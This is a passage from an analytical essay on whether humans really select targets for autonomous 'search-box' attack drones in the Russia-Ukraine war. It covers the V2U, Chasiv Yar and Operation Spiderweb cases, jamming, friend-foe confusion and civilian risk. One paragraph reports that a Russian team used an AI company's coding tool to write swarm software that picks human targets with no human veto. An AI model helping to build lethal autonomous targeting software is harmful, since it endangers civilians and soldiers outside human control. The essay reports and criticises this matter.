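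The word "groups" suggests that the drone may have had a role in choosing the target. If an operator marked a row of aircraft and the link then failed, the onboard software might have chosen which one to hit. That would resemble Case 2 under good conditions, with the group in view at the moment of selection and no other group likely to take its place. Under the American directive, such a row would count as a specific target group. But Just Security's account is second-hand and does not establish how often a drone had to finish the attack alone.

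| Attack or weapon | What people reportedly fixed | What the drone reportedly chose | Main evidence | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | A planned mission | The vehicle or people to hit | Wreckage and Ukrainian intelligence | Case 3 |
| Chasiv Yar quadcopters | An area | Every target in it | The developer's interview | Case 3, but with no target class |
| Zaporizhzhia Molniya | One petrol station | An object at the station | Wreckage and Ukrainian officials | Case 1, with a place instead of a tank |
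| Operation Spiderweb | Target groups on a screen | Possibly one aircraft in a group | A second-hand account | Case 1, or Case 2 with the group in view |

### How Ukrainians describe the human's part

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. According to Small Wars Journal's August article, the country also prohibits AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, this would ban the lock-on guidance that Ukrainian units already use. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence praises that guidance in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, reporting that successful strikes with it had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The journal's earlier article gives a more plausible version of the rule, under which Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. That would allow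 software to steer a drone towards a target that a person had chosen.

A Ukrainian commander told *New Scientist* that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools and that a human picks the target and starts the attack, according to a summary in AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*. He can speak with authority about his own unit, but not about every brigade or a secret test.

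Ukraine's interceptor drones, which destroy Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones in the air, follow the same pattern. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that one new system automates 95 per cent of an interception. Ukrainian News' *Interceptor drones that autonomously shoot down Shahed scaled up in Ukraine* explains that an operator first tracks the incoming aircraft, selects one and orders the attack. The 95 per cent is the machine's share of the work, and a person still selects the target, even if that takes only a moment.

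Fedorov wanted to go further. In a June 2026 interview, reported in dev.ua's *Fedorov*, he predicted that cheap drones would soon "search for targets and destroy them" on their own. According to Meduza, he has also said that Ukrainian forces are using Russian-occupied Crimea to test systems that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. A test against real targets in wartime comes close to ordinary use, though Kyiv could argue that testing a weapon is not the same as fielding it.

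Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports that in October 2026 military officials still said people decide on the use of lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting nearer. The officials' wording would be true of an operator who marks an area and launches a drone into it, because that person has decided to use lethal force. The commander's statement that a human picks the target is a stronger claim. It is unclear from these statements whether drawing a box would satisfy Ukraine's own rule.

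Human approval can also depend heavily on the software. In *"Found It, Hit It"*, a Ukrainian-language report from the same month, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote someone praising AI that spots a target a kilometre away and frames it with a square when "you may not even see the target" yourself. An operator who approves that square has formally picked the object, but how much judgement this involves depends on whether they wait until they can see what is inside the square.

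Russian public statements are less helpful. It is unclear which company developed the V2U, so there is no manufacturer's account of what its operator does. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, has since 2021 promoted swarms in which a person designates the targets and software divides up the work, but CSIS found no evidence that Russia has fielded them. In September 2026 DroneXL relayed a report from the American AI company Anthropic that a freelance Russian team had used its coding tool to build swarm software that picks targets, including people, with no human veto. Writing such software falls far short of using it in combat, but the report suggests that a small team can attempt to write it without a state programme.

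### Jamming and the edges of the box

Jamming is one of the main reasons to use a search-box drone at the front. An operator who cannot keep a link open has to let the drone finish alone or abandon the attack. Removing the modem, as the makers of the V2U apparently did, leaves no control signal to jam, but it also removes the operator's only way to call the drone back.

This weakens the human view most in Case 1, because the operator can no longer cancel the attack if a scout drone shows the tank driving off. The operator can only set a very short window and launch while the tank is still in place.

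Jamming can also make a drone search outside the box drawn on the map, because the drone must know its own position to stay inside. The HUR found only one satellite navigation module on the V2U and concluded that Russia had probably stopped relying on satellites because of Ukrainian jamming, according to the LIGA.net article *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. The drone seems instead to compare its camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

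As an invented example, suppose this method can be wrong by up to 200 metres in any direction. The 500-metre box in Case 1 then puts nearly 0.8 square kilometres at risk, about three times its planned area. The 20-square-kilometre box in Cases 2 and 3 grows by less than a fifth. Poor navigation therefore matters most for small boxes, which best support a claim of human selection. Drawing a line around a village to exclude it also becomes riskier.

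### What the sensors can tell apart

Both armies use tanks and troop carriers of Soviet design, and each has captured vehicles from the other. A target profile that fits a Russian T-72 will therefore fit many Ukrainian ones. The operator has to keep friendly armour out of the search box because the drone may be unable to distinguish it from enemy armour. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, helps units tell friend from foe. But a drone that has lost its link cannot receive updates from Delta, so its attack would be based on where friendly vehicles were at launch.

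Civilian vehicles are a harder problem because, as Long War Journal points out, both Ukrainian and Russian troops often travel in them. If the targets in the attack on Velykyi Burluk were civilian and the drones chose them, Long War Journal suggests that either the software could not distinguish military from civilian targets or Russia had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

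An army that limits the drone to tanks will avoid most of these mistakes but miss much of the enemy's transport. If it adds vans to the target class, how often the drone hits civilian vans depends on who drives vans in that area. Suppose, as an invented example, that 19 in 20 vans near the trenches carry soldiers, but only one in 20 does 40 km behind them. A drone that cannot tell the vans apart would hit a civilian one in 5 per cent of its strikes on vans near the trenches and in 95 per cent further back. The same drone could operate in both places, since estimates of the electric V2U's range run from 40 to 80 km.

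Few features that a sensor can detect distinguish soldiers on foot from civilians. A drone limited to vehicles avoids choosing people as targets, but it is little use against infantry who walk to their positions. That gives armies a reason to widen the target class, as the reported instruction at Chasiv Yar did.

Strikes on decoys cause less human harm, but they show how much a search-box strike depends on the target profile. The crew of a scout drone can watch a suspicious tank for an hour to see whether anyone climbs in. A search-box drone that finds a matching image may have only seconds, and by then no person is checking the match. The Lancet that struck debris at least had an operator who had already pointed it at a real vehicle.

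### Does an empty zone make the box precise?

Most civilians have left some stretches of the front. Smith argues that letting a machine choose targets is easier to justify there than in a city, because a commander has more reason to assume that anyone moving is hostile. Someone who holds that the human selects the targets can add that, if everything in the search box is a lawful target, it hardly matters which one the drone picks.

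The argument is partly persuasive for attacks on vehicles. An operator who has watched an evacuated road for days and seen only military traffic knows a good deal about what the drone will hit. But the claim that an area is "empty" needs evidence, because some residents refuse to leave, others return for belongings, and volunteers drive in to evacuate people. Velykyi Burluk still had a parcel depot and a market. If a commander treats any movement as proof of hostility, the drone may be sent to attack civilians, such as an old woman fetching water, as well as soldiers.

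Even a reliable report that no civilians remain in the search box does not establish who selected the target. If the last family leaves a box containing 30 soldiers, two tanks and several trucks, the attack becomes much less likely to kill a civilian, but the operator knows no more than before about which soldier or vehicle the drone will strike. At Chasiv Yar, the Ukrainians reportedly had to send other drones afterwards to find out what the attack had hit.

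A search box carries out a person's choice of target only if nothing else in it, not even another enemy tank, matches the target profile. Choosing an area without civilians does not ensure this, because the parts of the front that civilians have left are often where the enemy has the most soldiers and vehicles. A box there may be relatively safe for civilians but still leave the drone many targets to choose from.
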